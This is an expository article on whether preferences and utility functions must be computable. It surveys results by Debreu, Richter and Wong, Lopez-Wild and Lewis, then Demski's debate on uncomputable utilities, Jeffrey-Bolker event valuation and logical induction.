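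A preference ranking can lack a computable utility function even if an algorithm can confirm every true statement that one outcome is at least as good as another. Suppose there is a red ticket and a blue ticket for every program, and an agent prefers tickets for later programs to tickets for earlier ones. Between two tickets for the same program, she prefers the red one if the program runs forever and is indifferent if it halts. An algorithm can confirm every true "at least as good as" statement about these tickets. For example, it can confirm that a blue ticket is at least as good as the red ticket for the same program by running that program until it halts. But a computable utility function would also let an algorithm confirm that a red ticket is strictly better, and so that the program never halts. This would solve the halting problem, so every utility function for her ranking is uncomputable.

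### Debreu's theorem and a counterexample

No program can list all the options of someone who can buy any amount of coffee and any amount of milk. With so many options, some rankings have no utility function. Suppose a buyer always prefers the bundle with more coffee and uses milk only to break ties. For each amount of coffee, adding a litre of milk would have to raise her utility, which leaves an interval between the two values. Intervals for different amounts of coffee could not overlap, so each would contain a different fraction. This is impossible because there are more possible amounts of coffee than fractions.

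In 1954 the economist Gérard Debreu gave conditions that exclude such cases. Preferences over bundles are continuous if, whenever someone prefers one bundle to another, small enough changes to either bundle preserve that preference. The coffee buyer's preferences are not continuous, since losing a drop of coffee matters more to her than gaining a litre of milk. Debreu's theorem implies that complete, transitive and continuous preferences over bundles of goods always have a continuous utility function. The usual proof first assigns utilities to a list of bundles, such as those with fractional amounts, and then finds the utilities of all other bundles as limits.

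Debreu's theorem is not about programs, and Bridges and Richman (1991) showed in *A recursive counterexample to Debreu's theorem* that it can fail when everything involved has to be computable ("recursive" is an older word for "computable"). The original theorem still holds, but its proof does not give a general method for computing utilities, and a computable version has to specify what a program can do with the agent's preferences.

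### A version for computable bundles

Richter and Wong (1996) proved such a version in *Computability of Preference, Utility, and Demand*. They assume that people cannot use what they cannot compute, so each bundle consists of amounts that a program can approximate to any precision. A preference is computable if a single program takes the programs for any two bundles and outputs 1 exactly when the agent prefers the first bundle. Otherwise, it may run forever.

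They prove that every computable preference over these bundles has a computable utility function, and that every computable utility function represents a computable preference. They could not follow Debreu's construction, because it requires a test for indifference, which generally does not exist. Their proof uses only strict preferences:

1. A program builds a list of bundles with fractional amounts, no two of them equally good. It adds a bundle only after confirming that the agent strictly prefers it, or strictly prefers the other, in a comparison with each bundle already on the list.
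2. It chooses the bundles so that whenever she prefers one bundle to another, some bundle on the list lies strictly between them in her ranking. There is always one to find, because her ranking has no jumps along the straight line between two bundles.
3. It gives the listed bundles fractions between 0 and 1 that match her ranking.
4. To find the utility of any other bundle, it looks for listed bundles that are better and listed bundles that are worse. If the new bundle is worse than one at 5/8 and better than one at 9/16, its utility lies between those fractions. Further comparisons bring the bounds as close together as required.

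Richter and Wong do not need to assume continuity, because every computable preference over these bundles is continuous. The coffee buyer's preferences are not continuous, so they are uncomputable. If two bundles contain the same amount of coffee and only the first contains milk, a program would have to confirm that the second does not contain slightly more coffee before it could confirm that she prefers the first. The agent with the button raises a similar difficulty, because no program that reads the daily record can confirm that the button is never pressed.

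Their theorem covers one kind of domain and one definition of computable preference. The counterexample must fall outside those assumptions, so it is compatible with the theorem. The later paper *Computable preference and utility* (Richter and Wong, 2000) cites it.

### Starting from purchases

Economists often observe what people buy but not how they rank every pair of bundles. If a shopper buys one bundle when she could have afforded another, economists say she has revealed a preference for the first. Under the Strong Axiom of Revealed Preference, these preferences cannot form a cycle.

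Richter and Wong consider any finite set of observations in which the shopper spends her whole income and the prices, incomes and amounts are computable. They show that if the observations satisfy the axiom, there is a computable utility function that ranks each bundle she bought above every other bundle she could afford.

With infinitely many observations, a shopper's purchases may fit no computable utility function, even if a program computes what she buys at every combination of prices and income. Richter and Wong use an example that Leonid Hurwicz and Richter published in 1971. In it, the shopper's purchases satisfy the axiom and reveal that she prefers a bundle x to a bundle y, and y to each of an endless series of bundles that approach x. Any utility function for her purchases must give x a higher value than y, and y a higher value than every bundle in the series, so it jumps at x.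 Computable utility functions on these bundles are continuous, so none fits her purchases.

Predicting a shopper's purchases from her utility function is easier than recovering the function from her purchases. Richter and Wong prove that if she has a computable utility function and likes any mixture of two bundles at least as much as the worse of them, then every budget has a computable best bundle. If the best bundle is always unique, a single program can find it for every budget, given the prices and her income.

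### Gambles and expected utility

Predicting an agent's choices under risk requires utilities whose averages match her preferences over lotteries, as in the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem. Fractions that only match her ranking of outcomes are not enough. Lopez-Wild proves a computable version of the theorem for a very large set of lotteries, which he calls gambles.

The outcomes may form a continuum, such as all possible sums of money. There must be a list of simple outcomes, such as fractions of a pound, that come arbitrarily close to every outcome, and a program must be able to compute the distance between any two simple outcomes. The gambles are all the probability distributions over outcomes, including bell curves. A simple gamble has finitely many simple outcomes, each with a fraction as its probability. Two gambles are close if the first can be turned into the second by moving almost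 all of its probability a short distance and the small remainder any distance.

Lopez-Wild makes these assumptions about the agent's preferences:

- She can compare any two gambles, and her preferences are transitive.
- Small enough changes to a gamble do not reverse a strict preference.
- For each simple gamble, a program can list regions that together contain exactly the gambles she strictly prefers to it. It can do the same for the gambles she likes less, and one method works for all simple gambles.
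- Her preferences satisfy the independence and continuity axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern.

He proves that she then has a computable utility function on outcomes, and that she prefers one gamble to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility.

The proof starts with two simple gambles, a bad one worth 0 and a better one worth 1. To confirm that a third gamble is worth more than 3/4, a program checks that the agent strictly prefers it to a lottery that gives the better gamble with probability 3/4 and the bad one otherwise. To confirm that it is worth more than 2, the program checks that she strictly prefers a lottery with equal chances of the third gamble and the bad one to getting the better gamble for certain.

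The procedure resembles the one for approximating the traveller's utility for Bangkok, but the program does not need an answer to every question. Suppose a gamble is worth exactly 1/2. A search for confirmation that the traveller prefers it to an even lottery would never end, since she is indifferent. The program can instead run two searches at the same time, one for confirmation that the gamble is worth more than 3/8 and the other for confirmation that it is worth less than 5/8. At least one search succeeds for any gamble, and repeating the method with closer numbers narrows down the gamble's value.

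Lopez-Wild says the same proof shows that an oracle for an agent's preferences is enough to compute her utilities. A scientist who could find out any of her preferences could therefore compute a utility function and use it to predict her other choices. The theorem does not guarantee that the computation would be fast enough to be useful, and he leaves the search for efficient methods to later work.

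The theorem shows that her preferences have at least one computable utility function, but others may be uncomputable. Multiplying a computable one by tau, the uncomputable number that records which programs halt, usually gives an uncomputable function that represents the same preferences.

The assumptions also exclude agents whose utility has no upper or lower limit. If an agent's utility were the number of pounds she owns, some gambles in this large set would have an infinite or undefined expected utility, so she could not use expected utility to rank them all.

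Lopez-Wild proves the converse, that a computable utility function yields preferences that meet all his assumptions, only for sets of outcomes that are computably compact. A set is computably compact if, whenever a program lists regions that together cover the set, it can find finitely many of them that cover it. The numbers from 0 to 1, including both ends, are an example. Lopez-Wild leaves open whether the converse holds without this condition.

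He presents computable agents as a "principled middle ground" between the ideal agents of decision theory and the agents with limited time and memory that cognitive scientists study. The theorem supports this proposal by showing that the theory keeps its central result when restricted to computable preferences. But the theorem assumes computability from the start, so it does not show that rationality requires computable preferences. The traveller's preferences satisfy the original axioms and fail only the new requirement about what programs can list.

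Lopez-Wild suggests looking next for a computable version of Savage's theorem, which does not take the probabilities as given. In the related paper *Computable Qualitative Probability*, Lopez-Wild studies how to compute numerical probabilities from an agent's judgments about which events are more likely.

### Lewis on choosing from every menu

Alain Lewis came to a more pessimistic conclusion about choice functions, which pick one or more options from every menu in some family. Kramer proved in 1974 that if there are infinitely many options, a machine with a fixed, finite memory cannot make rational choices from every finite menu. In *Recursive Rational Choice*, Lewis (1981) set out to prove a similar result for Turing machines.

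Lewis considers agents who pick the best options on each menu according to a ranking that a program can compute. One program can list the menus and another can list the choices, but he concludes that no program can determine which choices belong to which menus.

This conclusion depends heavily on how he codes the options. Each option consists of real quantities, and the code for a quantity is the number of a program that approximates it. The proof requires a program that can decide whether any given whole number is the code of a chosen option. Even a rule that anyone could follow, such as always choosing exactly one litre of milk, fails this test. Infinitely many programs approximate the number 1, and no program can tell all of them apart from the rest, because it would have to determine which programs keep producing approximations forever.

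Lewis also gives an example with whole numbers. The menus are {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, and the agent always picks the largest number. He claims that no program can realise this choice function. That is wrong if the program receives each menu as a written list, because it can print the last number.

Choosing the largest number on a menu becomes uncomputable if the program receives each menu as another program that tests which numbers are on it. For each program p, let the menu contain 0 and, if p halts, the number of steps p takes. We can test whether a number is on this menu by running p for that many steps. The largest number is 0 exactly when p never halts, so a program that always found the largest number would solve the halting problem, even though no menu contains more than two numbers.

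Lewis took his theorem to show that lists of menus and choices do not contain enough information for a program to match them. He warned readers not to infer from it that this kind of rational choice does not exist.

The table compares what each setting provides with what it requires. The positive results either allow a program to run forever when the agent is indifferent or provide a test for indifference.

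| Setting | What programs can do | What is required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed outcomes | Decide every comparison, including ties | A fraction for each outcome | Always possible |
| Listed outcomes | Confirm every strict preference | Approximate utilities | Always possible |
| Computable reading of Debreu's theorem (Bridges and Richman) | Work with continuous preferences in computable form | A computable utility function | Can fail |
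| Bundles of computable amounts (Richter and Wong) | Confirm every strict preference | Approximate utilities | Always possible |
| Purchases at all prices and incomes (Richter and Wong) | Compute every purchase | A computable utility function that explains them all | Can fail |
| Gambles (Lopez-Wild) | List the gambles better and worse than each simple one | Approximate utilities whose averages match her preferences | Always possible under his assumptions |
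| Menus of coded options (Lewis) | List the menus and the choices | Recognise every code of a chosen option | Impossible |

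## Arguments that an agent's utility function must be computable

The theorems of Richter and Wong and of Lopez-Wild assume computable preferences, so they do not show that every rational agent must have them. There are three arguments for this stronger claim, based on how an agent uses her utility function, where her utilities come from, and how much easier computable functions are to optimise. Opponents reply with examples of sensible desires that no computable utility function seems to represent.

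### The argument from use

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski states this argument before rejecting it. If an agent cannot evaluate her utility function, he asks, how is she supposed to use it? Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. An agent chooses by means of her utility function.
2. Using a function means evaluating it.
3. A program could do everything the agent does.
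4. Therefore, a program can evaluate her utility function, which makes it computable.

The conclusion does not follow even if all three premises are true. An agent evaluates only finitely many cases in her lifetime, each to limited precision, so a lookup table could hold all the results. To rule out uncomputable functions, premise 2 would have to be that she has one method that gives the right value in every possible case, to any precision. The argument starts from the plausible claim that she cannot use a value that is unavailable when she chooses, but its conclusion also covers cases she will never face.

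Many economists would also reject premise 1. Lopez-Wild quotes Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage, who held that people behave "as if they calculated and compared expected utility". On their view, the theory succeeds if it predicts choices accurately, so the agent need not be able to evaluate her utility function.

Other researchers accept premise 1. In Bayesian cognitive science, psychologists explain planning, vision and movement by assuming that the brain, or some part of it, represents and calculates with probabilities and utilities. If they are right and premise 3 is true, the function the brain calculates is computable. But that function may only approximate what the person wants. One commenter on Demski's essay pointed out that a brain need not be a perfect judge of how desirable the world is.

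### Comparing options without evaluating them

Another commenter disputed premise 2. A general who wants to win a war can tell that some moves make victory more likely, even though she cannot work out the probability of victory from everything she knows. The head of a company compares a cost with a gain, using a rough sense of what each is worth, without estimating total profits under every option. Someone who sees a $100 bill on the ground can pick it up without planning how to spend it.

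An agent can sometimes use an uncomputable utility function to make a choice without evaluating the function. Suppose each world contains a program and some money, and an agent's utility is the number of pounds she has, plus 1 if the program ever halts. No program computes this function for every world. But if she is offered either £5 or £3, and her choice does not affect the program, taking £5 is better by 2 whether or not the program halts.

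This works because the program adds the same amount to both options. To choose between two programs, she would need to know something about what each of them does. Local comparisons explain how an agent with uncomputable preferences could make many of her choices, but not all of them. If a program can list the outcomes and confirm every strict preference between them, the agent has a computable utility function.

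A reply in the same discussion defends a weaker version of premise 2. Agents have to learn their rough valuations from something. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, estimates how good an unfinished position is, but it learned to do this from feedback on finished games, which a program can score. Shortcuts may therefore depend on someone being able to evaluate complete outcomes at some point.

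A learner needs feedback on enough cases to make good estimates, but not on every case. Suppose someone is learning to guess which programs halt. She eventually sees the result when a program halts, but she gets feedback on a program that runs forever only if someone proves that it does. These examples may teach her a great deal, even though the halting function is uncomputable. The reply therefore shows only that some of the function's values must be available to her, which is a much weaker condition than computability.

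An agent can also ignore rare exceptions. Perhaps no program could determine the winner of every conceivable war, because some endings would be too strange to classify. If those endings have a total probability of 1 in 1,000 and all utilities lie between 0 and 1, assigning them the wrong utilities changes an expected utility by at most 0.001.

If using a function did require evaluating it, computability would be too weak a requirement. A real agent has limited time and memory, so her utility function would have to be tractable. Lopez-Wild acknowledges that efficient computation may be the true limit on human thought.

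### "I can't use a number if I can't compute it"

Richter and Wong apply a similar principle to every number in economic life, including prices and quantities: "I can't use a number if I can't compute it". They say the same of preferences. Applied to utilities, the principle gives this argument:

1. An agent cannot use a number that she cannot compute.
2. She uses her utilities when she chooses.
3. Therefore, her utilities are computable.

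Premise 2 again assumes that the agent calculates with utilities, and premise 1 is also doubtful. A carpenter can cut a piece of string to the width of an alcove and use it to choose a shelf that fits. She uses the width without knowing any of its digits, so she could do this even if no program could compute them.

Richter and Wong explain that "I can't compute it" means that I do not have an algorithm for the number's digits. Their formal definition requires only that an algorithm exist. By that definition, the number that is 1 if the Turing machine Antihydra halts and 0 if it never does is computable, but nobody knows which program computes it, so in the ordinary sense nobody has an algorithm for it. Anyone who uses the informal explanation to justify the definition is therefore wrongly treating numbers that are unavailable to an agent as uncomputable.

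Their other reason for the restriction is that it lets agents communicate prices and quantities without an uncountable vocabulary. Every computable number has a whole-number code, namely the number of a program that approximates it. But every number that people can define in a given language also has a whole-number code, because the definitions can be numbered too. Tau, whose binary digits record which programs halt, has a short definition but is not computable. The need to communicate therefore supports only Richter and Wong's looser limit, which allows every definable number.

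These points affect only the claim that real agents are limited to computable numbers, not the theorems about what happens if they are.

### The argument from judgement

One of Demski's commenters offered a different argument, which does not depend on how an agent uses her utility function:

1. An agent's judgements determine her utility function.
2. A program could produce all her judgements.
3. Whatever those judgements determine is computable.
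4. Therefore, her utility function is computable.

The commenter says a real agent is "incapable of thinking uncomputable thoughts". This could mean that no uncomputable process occurs in her head, or that she cannot think about anything uncomputable. The second claim is false, since anyone who understands the definition of tau can think about it. So the argument has to rest on how judgements determine utilities.

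Wedgwood treats utility as a measure of how strongly an agent prefers some prospects to others, which fits premise 1 if her judgements express her preferences. He contrasts this with a view he quotes from Lara Buchak, on which a utility function corresponds to a "real mental state" and preferences are only a way to discover it. On that view, an agent's judgements are evidence of her utilities but do not determine them.

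If judgements determine an agent's utilities, they must include judgements she never actually makes, because those she makes in her life are too few to do so. For example, all 1,001 of the traveller's choices between Bangkok and lotteries whose probabilities have three decimal places are consistent with both computable and uncomputable utilities for Bangkok.

The argument is much stronger if an agent's utilities depend on her present dispositions, meaning how she would answer if asked to compare any two options. Suppose a program models her exactly and she would answer every such question. We could then run the program to find her answers and use them to approximate her utility for any outcome on a list that a program can produce. So if her answers fit any utility function at all, they fit a computable one.

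This conclusion is substantial, but its conditions are hard to meet. Some questions would take longer than a lifetime to read. Real people also give answers that violate the axioms of expected utility theory, as many do in Allais's example, and then no utility function, computable or not, fits their dispositions.

### Judgements after unlimited reflection

Many people would say that what an agent really wants can differ from what she would say she wants today. According to *[Altruist Support] How to determine your utility function*, an online essay, a utility function is not supposed to match the agent's current behaviour, because then she would already be perfectly rational, so she has to look for what she really wants. Suppose this is whatever she would settle on after unlimited reflection.

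Premise 3 is then false. An agent might want programs to halt and reflect on a program p by running one more step of it each day. She values p at 0 until it halts and at 1 from then on. A program could compute her judgement on any given day, but no program could compute her final judgement of every program, because it would solve the halting problem.

Therefore, even if the agent's judgements are computable at every stage, her utility function is only guaranteed to be limit-computable, and only if she eventually settles on a value for every outcome. The argument treats her final judgement as one more output of the program that produces her daily judgements. She has each daily judgement on the day she makes it, but she may never be able to tell that a judgement is final.

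Her reflection might also never end. One participant in the discussion imagined someone trying to reconcile the values of classical economics with those of a hippie. The two outlooks differ on what is valuable, so combining them takes philosophical work, and the participant saw no reason to assume it is ever finished. A critic answered that people are only partly coherent, and that it is better to treat their preferences as changing over time than to expect the mathematics of rationality to reconcile them.

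A defender of the argument could add that the agent can calculate in advance how long she must reflect to come within any given margin of her final utilities. Those utilities would then be computable for the same reason that pi is. But an agent can be a computable system without being able to calculate how long she must reflect.

### The argument from convenience

Computable utility functions are also easier to work with, which suggests another argument:

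1. Some powerful methods of optimisation work only for computable utility functions.
2. Requiring computability excludes no preferences that matter.
3. Therefore, a theory of rational choice should require it.

Demski expresses premise 2 when he asks, on behalf of the view he rejects, "What is there to lose?" Premise 1 is true but implies less than it seems to, because a computable function can still be very hard to optimise, as in Camara's example of the fruit tickets.

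Opponents answer with the slogan "the utility function is not up for grabs", the title of a LessWrong wiki entry that Zack M. Davis created and Vladimir Nesov revised. According to the entry, decision theory helps an agent get what she wants but does not tell her what to want. She does not have different desires merely because they would make her life easier.

In 2012 the LessWrong user DanielLC suggested that the slogan should be reversed, since each person can have her own utility function. Nesov replied that a utility function is part of the statement of the problem, and that the agent cannot change it. The two remarks are compatible, since it may be rational for different people to want different things but not for anyone to swap her goals for easier ones.

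The entry makes an exception for people whose desires are inconsistent or who are mistaken about what they want. Uncomputable preferences need not be inconsistent, since the traveller's preferences satisfy all the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. The difficulty of evaluating a goal also doesn't show that someone is mistaken about having it. A mother may want to bring up her children well even if she finds it hard to tell whether she is doing so.

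The slogan applies only to an agent who already has desires, so it cannot be used to answer an engineer choosing a goal for a machine or a theorist deciding what to study first. A reviewer of Demski's essay doubted that anyone needs uncomputable utility functions and argued that researchers should first understand the simplest interesting case. That is a good reason to begin with computable functions, but the fact that certain methods are unavailable for uncomputable preferences does not show that nobody has such preferences.

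### The counter-argument from sensible desires

The most direct way to attack premise 2 is to describe a reasonable desire that the requirement would exclude:

1. Only uncomputable utility functions represent certain sensible desires.
2. Rationality does not forbid sensible desires.
3. Therefore, a rational agent's utility function can be uncomputable.

Commenters on Demski's essay gave three examples:

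- A computer runs a program and makes a payment if the program halts. An agent wants the payment.
- A universe follows the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell on a grid lives or dies depending on its neighbours. Some region may contain a pattern that will one day destroy every living creature. An agent prefers universes without such a pattern.
- For every program, there is a possible utopia that lasts until the program halts. An agent prefers the utopias that last forever.

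Each example has to cover infinitely many programs or universes, because the answer to any single yes-or-no question is computable.

If someone built the device today, as the commenter who proposed the payment thought possible, its payments would be computable but intractable. A real computer has a fixed amount of memory and can be in only finitely many states, so it must eventually halt or return to an earlier state and repeat itself. A program with unlimited time and memory could therefore always determine whether the payment would be made. Nobody could wait for every run to halt or repeat, because the number of possible states for a computer with a gigabyte of memory has more than two billion digits. To make the payments uncomputable, the device's owners would have to be ready to add memory forever.

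Another commenter objected that money is not utility, since a payment does an agent no good if she dies before the program halts. Suppose an agent cares only about money she receives in the next 60 years, and the computer performs a billion steps per second. Then only the first 1.9 × 10¹⁸ steps matter to her, so her utility is computable.

This objection works for an agent who cares only about what she can spend. Many people also care about what happens after they die, which is one reason they write wills. If utility measures the strength of preferences, as Wedgwood holds, a payment to an agent's descendants can add to her utility even if she never learns of it. The utopia and Game of Life examples do not involve payments.

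A large domain does not by itself prevent a utility function from being computable. For example, the agent who counts each good day for half as much as the day before has a computable utility function on uncountably many endless records. This responds to a commenter who asked why anyone would expect a utility function over worlds to be computable, since space seems to be continuous and describing a world may therefore take infinitely many bits.

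### Endless utopias and fixed risks

A computable utility function can rank every endless utopia above every utopia that ends, although the commenter who proposed the utopias claimed otherwise. Suppose each step of a program takes a year, and let a utopia have a utility of 1 − 1/2ᵗ if its program halts after t years and 1 if the program never halts. This is 1 minus the utility of the same program's box in the earlier example of a box for every program, so this function is computable too. It ranks longer utopias above shorter ones and endless utopias highest.

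The example works only if the agent has a stronger preference. Suppose she would always give up a temporary utopia, however long, for a lottery with a 99 per cent chance of an endless utopia and a 1 per cent chance of immediate disaster. If disaster has a utility of 0 and an endless utopia has a utility of 1, the lottery has a utility of 0.99, so every temporary utopia must have a utility of 0.99 or less. A program that approximated her utilities to within 0.001 could then distinguish endless utopias from temporary ones, and so solve the halting problem.

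With the computable function, she would refuse this lottery if her temporary utopia lasted seven years or more, because seven years are worth about 0.992. If the function rose more slowly, she would accept the lottery for longer temporary utopias, but no computable function would make her accept it for all of them. Her utility function is uncomputable because she would accept the lottery however long the temporary utopia lasted.

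The other examples also depend on indifference to time. As with the button, the utility becomes computable if the value of a payment shrinks towards 0 at a known rate as its arrival is delayed. The same is true of an agent in the Game of Life who minds the end of life less and less the later it comes. Requiring computability would therefore exclude some coherent preferences, but fewer than supporters of the counter-argument suggest.

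### Valuing outcomes and predicting them

Some participants accepted the examples but denied that they involve an uncomputable utility function. They said that, as with the agent who wants a correct map, only the function from programs to outcomes is uncomputable, and a table with two rows, "halts" and "never halts", gives the utilities. One commenter defended this division by saying that people usually know which outcomes they want better than they know how to achieve them. A Go player can see who has won a finished game, but she may be unable to find the next move even if someone tells her she has a winning strategy. Go is only an analogy, since a program with enough time could find the move.

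Another participant suggested that the outcome could be the complete record of the program's run rather than "never halts", because an observer of an endless run only ever learns that the program has not stopped yet. A program can produce this record one step at a time, so the function from programs to outcomes is computable. But then no program can compute the utility from the record, because it would have to determine whether the run ever ends.

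| Description of the outcome | From program to outcome | From outcome to utility | From program to utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Halts" or "never halts" | Uncomputable | Computable | Uncomputable |
| Complete record of the run | Computable | Uncomputable | Uncomputable |

The choice of description determines which of the two functions is uncomputable, but by Rice's theorem their combination is uncomputable either way. The participant who preferred the complete record asked why anyone would assign utilities to programs. The answer was that an agent might stand outside a universe and choose an action that determines which program the universe runs. She is then choosing between programs, so she can't decide what to do from a table of outcomes alone.

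The examples therefore refute the computability requirement for utility functions on programs or on complete physical descriptions of worlds, provided that the agent is indifferent to time in the way described. They do not refute it for functions on outcomes that already include the answer to the question she cares about.

A related objection distinguishes computing whether an event occurs from computing whether one prefers it to occur. A woman whose son is at sea knows that she wants his ship to return, although she cannot work out whether it will. Similarly, an agent can know that she prefers a program to halt without being able to tell whether it does. Calling her preference uncomputable because its object is uncomputable confuses the two, as does arguing that she cannot have the preference because she could never check whether it was satisfied.

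An agent's preference for halting is not enough for her to choose between two programs, or to decide how much to pay for a ticket that wins if a program halts. She also needs to judge how likely each program is to halt, which she can do without first assigning a utility to every complete world.

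## Valuing events instead of worlds

An agent can value an event directly, without first assigning a utility to every complete world in which it happens. In the 1960s the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker built a version of expected utility theory on this idea, in which both probabilities and values attach to events, meaning propositions such as "the train is late". *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* uses this approach to show how an agent can use a preference in calculations even if no program computes her utility function on worlds.

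### The value of an event

The approach has one central rule. The value of an event is the average of the values of its parts, weighted by their probabilities. If E is an event and A is any other event, then "E and A" and "E and not A" are the two parts of E, and

U(E) = [U(E and A) × P(E and A) + U(E and not A) × P(E and not A)] / P(E).

Suppose a commuter thinks there is a 0.4 chance that she will take the train tomorrow. She gives a probability of 0.3 to taking it and arriving on time, which she values at 8, and 0.1 to taking it and arriving late, which she values at 2. The value of taking the train is then (8 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.1) / 0.4, or 6.5.

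She can split the parts again. Suppose arriving on time is worth 9 if she gets a seat (probability 0.2) and 6 if she has to stand (probability 0.1). The average is (9 × 0.2 + 6 × 0.1) / 0.3 = 8, which matches her original value. If the average were 7, she would have to revise something. She can stop adding details when they no longer seem worth the trouble, because the rule doesn't require the value of a complete world. The Jeffrey-Bolker axioms assume that every event can be split further, so no description is complete, although Demski doubts that Jeffrey held this as a philosophical view.

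The value of an event depends on what the agent expects as well as on what she wants. If the commuter hears of a signal failure and thinks the train is as likely to be late as on time, the value of taking it falls from 6.5 to 5, though she wants the same things as before. One commenter on the essay found this unnatural. When he thinks about an action, he considers how likely its consequences are and how good they would be, and the approach seemed to require him to pretend that he doesn't. Demski replied that an agent can still reason this way by splitting an event into pieces, estimating the probability and value of each, and combining the results.

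Another commenter worried about how this framework values actions. An action's value is the value of the event that the agent performs it, which measures how welcome the news of that event would be. An action can therefore be good news just because it is a sign of something the agent wants, even if it does nothing to bring that thing about. Demski granted the point but noted that James Joyce also favours the Jeffrey-Bolker framework, even though he is a prominent defender of causal decision theory, which judges actions by what they cause.

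Demski has another reason to prefer events. A utility function on complete physical descriptions would have to identify people, tables and beauty from the positions of particles, whereas an agent who values events can value "my friend is happy" without knowing any physics. A later review of the essay accepts that this is a problem but finds only a hint of a solution. A full solution would have to specify the language the agent uses to express events and how her values change as she learns.

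### The button with beliefs

The button example shows how the change affects computability. The agent's utility is 10 if she ever presses the button and −10 if she never does, and no program can compute this from the endless daily record. Demski supposes that she initially assigns probability 1/2 to never pressing the button and 1/2ᵗ⁺¹ to first pressing it on day t. Day 1 gets 1/4, day 2 gets 1/8, and so on, so the probability that she ever presses it is 1/2.

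After n days without a press, two possibilities remain. She may never press the button, which had an initial probability of 1/2, or she may press it later. The initial probabilities of all the later days add up to 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. Her probability of ever pressing the button is therefore

(1/2ⁿ⁺¹) / (1/2ⁿ⁺¹ + 1/2) = 1/(1 + 2ⁿ).

Since a press is worth 10 and its absence −10, her expected utility is 20/(1 + 2ⁿ) − 10.

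| Idle days so far | Probability of ever pressing | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | −3.33 |
| 3 | 1/9 | −7.78 |

A program can calculate the expected utility exactly for any n. It doesn't need to read the whole record, because the agent starts with a probability that she will never press the button and updates it using only what she has seen so far. If she stays idle forever, her expected utility approaches −10, which is the true utility of that history. If she presses the button, it jumps to 10 and stays there. The estimates always converge to the true utility, but they aren't guaranteed to be close to it at any particular time. After ten idle days her expected utility is −9.98, and a press the next morning would still make the true utility 10.

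No computable utility function on histories could produce these values. Suppose the button works only once, so that the day of the press determines the whole history. Every history then has a positive probability, and the values of events fix its utility at 10 if it contains a press and −10 if it does not. This is the function that no program computes. But a computable utility function on strings of 0s and 1s always gives computable values for events if the probabilities are computable, because a finite table can approximate the function to within any tolerance and a program can average the entries. Requiring only the values of events to be computable therefore allows more preferences than requiring a computable utility function. Demski made this claim in a comment but admitted that he had not shown it in detail.

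The agent in the example would press the button immediately, because pressing is worth 10 and waiting is worth less as long as she has any doubt that she will press later. Demski warns that this does not solve the procrastination paradox, from which he took the button. In the paradox, an agent who is sure that she will press tomorrow has no reason to press today, and tomorrow she can reason the same way. Demski's example avoids this difficulty because he gives the agent doubts without explaining where they come from.

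### When a random program decides the day

Another question in the review is how often an agent can compute the values of the events she needs when she cannot compute the utility function. The utilities in its counterexample are still 10 and −10, and the only change is in what determines the day the button is pressed. Someone writes a program by tossing a coin, and a machine runs it at one step a day and presses the button on the day the program halts.

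This process is easy to simulate by tossing the coin whenever the program needs another digit. A program can also calculate the exact probability of a press within the first n days, because the machine can read at most n digits in n steps, which leaves only finitely many sequences of tosses to check. But the probability that the button is ever pressed is Chaitin's constant, Ω. The agent's expected utility is therefore 20Ω − 10, which no program can approximate to arbitrary precision.

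The probability of a press remains uncomputable however many days pass without one. If Ωₙ is the probability of a press in the first n days, then after n idle days the probability that a press is still to come is (Ω − Ωₙ)/(1 − Ωₙ). Because a program can calculate the fraction Ωₙ, any program that approximated the probability of a later press to every precision could be used to do the same for Ω.

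The example shows that valuing events does not always make expected utilities computable, even when a program can simulate the world. Expected utilities are still computable in Demski's own example, where the probabilities are different. Utility functions on worlds or outcomes have no advantage here, because an agent with a table of two outcomes, "pressed" and "never pressed", would need the same probability to calculate her expected utility. For one particular agent, the uncomputability may make little practical difference. On the machine that Calude and colleagues studied, the expected utility is about −9.8425, and the 64 binary digits they found determine it to within about 10⁻¹⁸.

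The objection also assumes that probabilities are countably additive. This means that if an event has an endless list of separate parts, such as a first press on day 1, on day 2 and so on, its probability equals the sum of theirs. The averaging rule splits an event into two parts at a time, so on its own it implies this only for finite lists. In a reply to another commenter, Demski called countable additivity the root of the computational difficulty. An agent can check only finitely many of her beliefs against one another, so she cannot enforce it.

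An agent who gives up countable additivity can avoid using the uncomputable number Ω, which is about 0.007875 on Calude's machine. She could use the exact probability that the button is pressed in the first n days, for every n, and assign a probability of 0.008 to its ever being pressed. Any finite set of these beliefs is consistent, because the probability for the first n days never exceeds 0.008, and a program can compute all the resulting expected utilities. But by the standards of ordinary probability theory, she makes a small permanent error. However many days pass without a press, she will think there is a chance of at least about 1 in 8,000 that one is still to come, when that chance should shrink towards 0.

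### Prices that no efficient trader can exploit

The agents described so far change their minds only when they observe something. Someone who wonders whether a program halts can also change her mind by thinking, but standard probability theory doesn't allow for this because its ideal agent is already certain of every mathematical truth. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes a standard for agents who have not yet worked out all these truths. Demski prefers it to the Jeffrey-Bolker axioms as a foundation for his view.

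They treat probabilities as prices. Each day a program sets a price between $0 and $1 for every claim in some formal language. A share in a claim is worth $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents expresses a probability of 0.7. Another process slowly publishes theorems, for instance by listing on day n all those with a proof of up to n symbols. Traders may buy and sell any number of shares at the listed prices. A trader is efficient if the time it takes to choose its orders for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

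Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is always 50 cents and its proof appears on day 10. A trader who buys one share a day risks at most $5 before the proof appears, and after that gains 50 cents a day forever. Garrabrant and colleagues say a trader exploits the market if, given what has been proved so far, its possible losses stay within a fixed limit but its possible gains do not. Prices satisfy their criterion if no efficient trader exploits them, and a program that produces such prices is a logical inductor.

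A trader can profit even from claims that nobody will ever settle. Suppose "A or B" is provable but neither A nor B is. A trader who buys ten shares in A at 20 cents and ten in B at 30 cents pays $5 for shares worth at least $10, because at least one of the two claims is true. If those prices persisted, the trader could repeat the purchase every day. The criterion therefore requires prices to be consistent with one another as well as to follow the proofs. It also makes the price of each claim converge. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy low and sell high forever.

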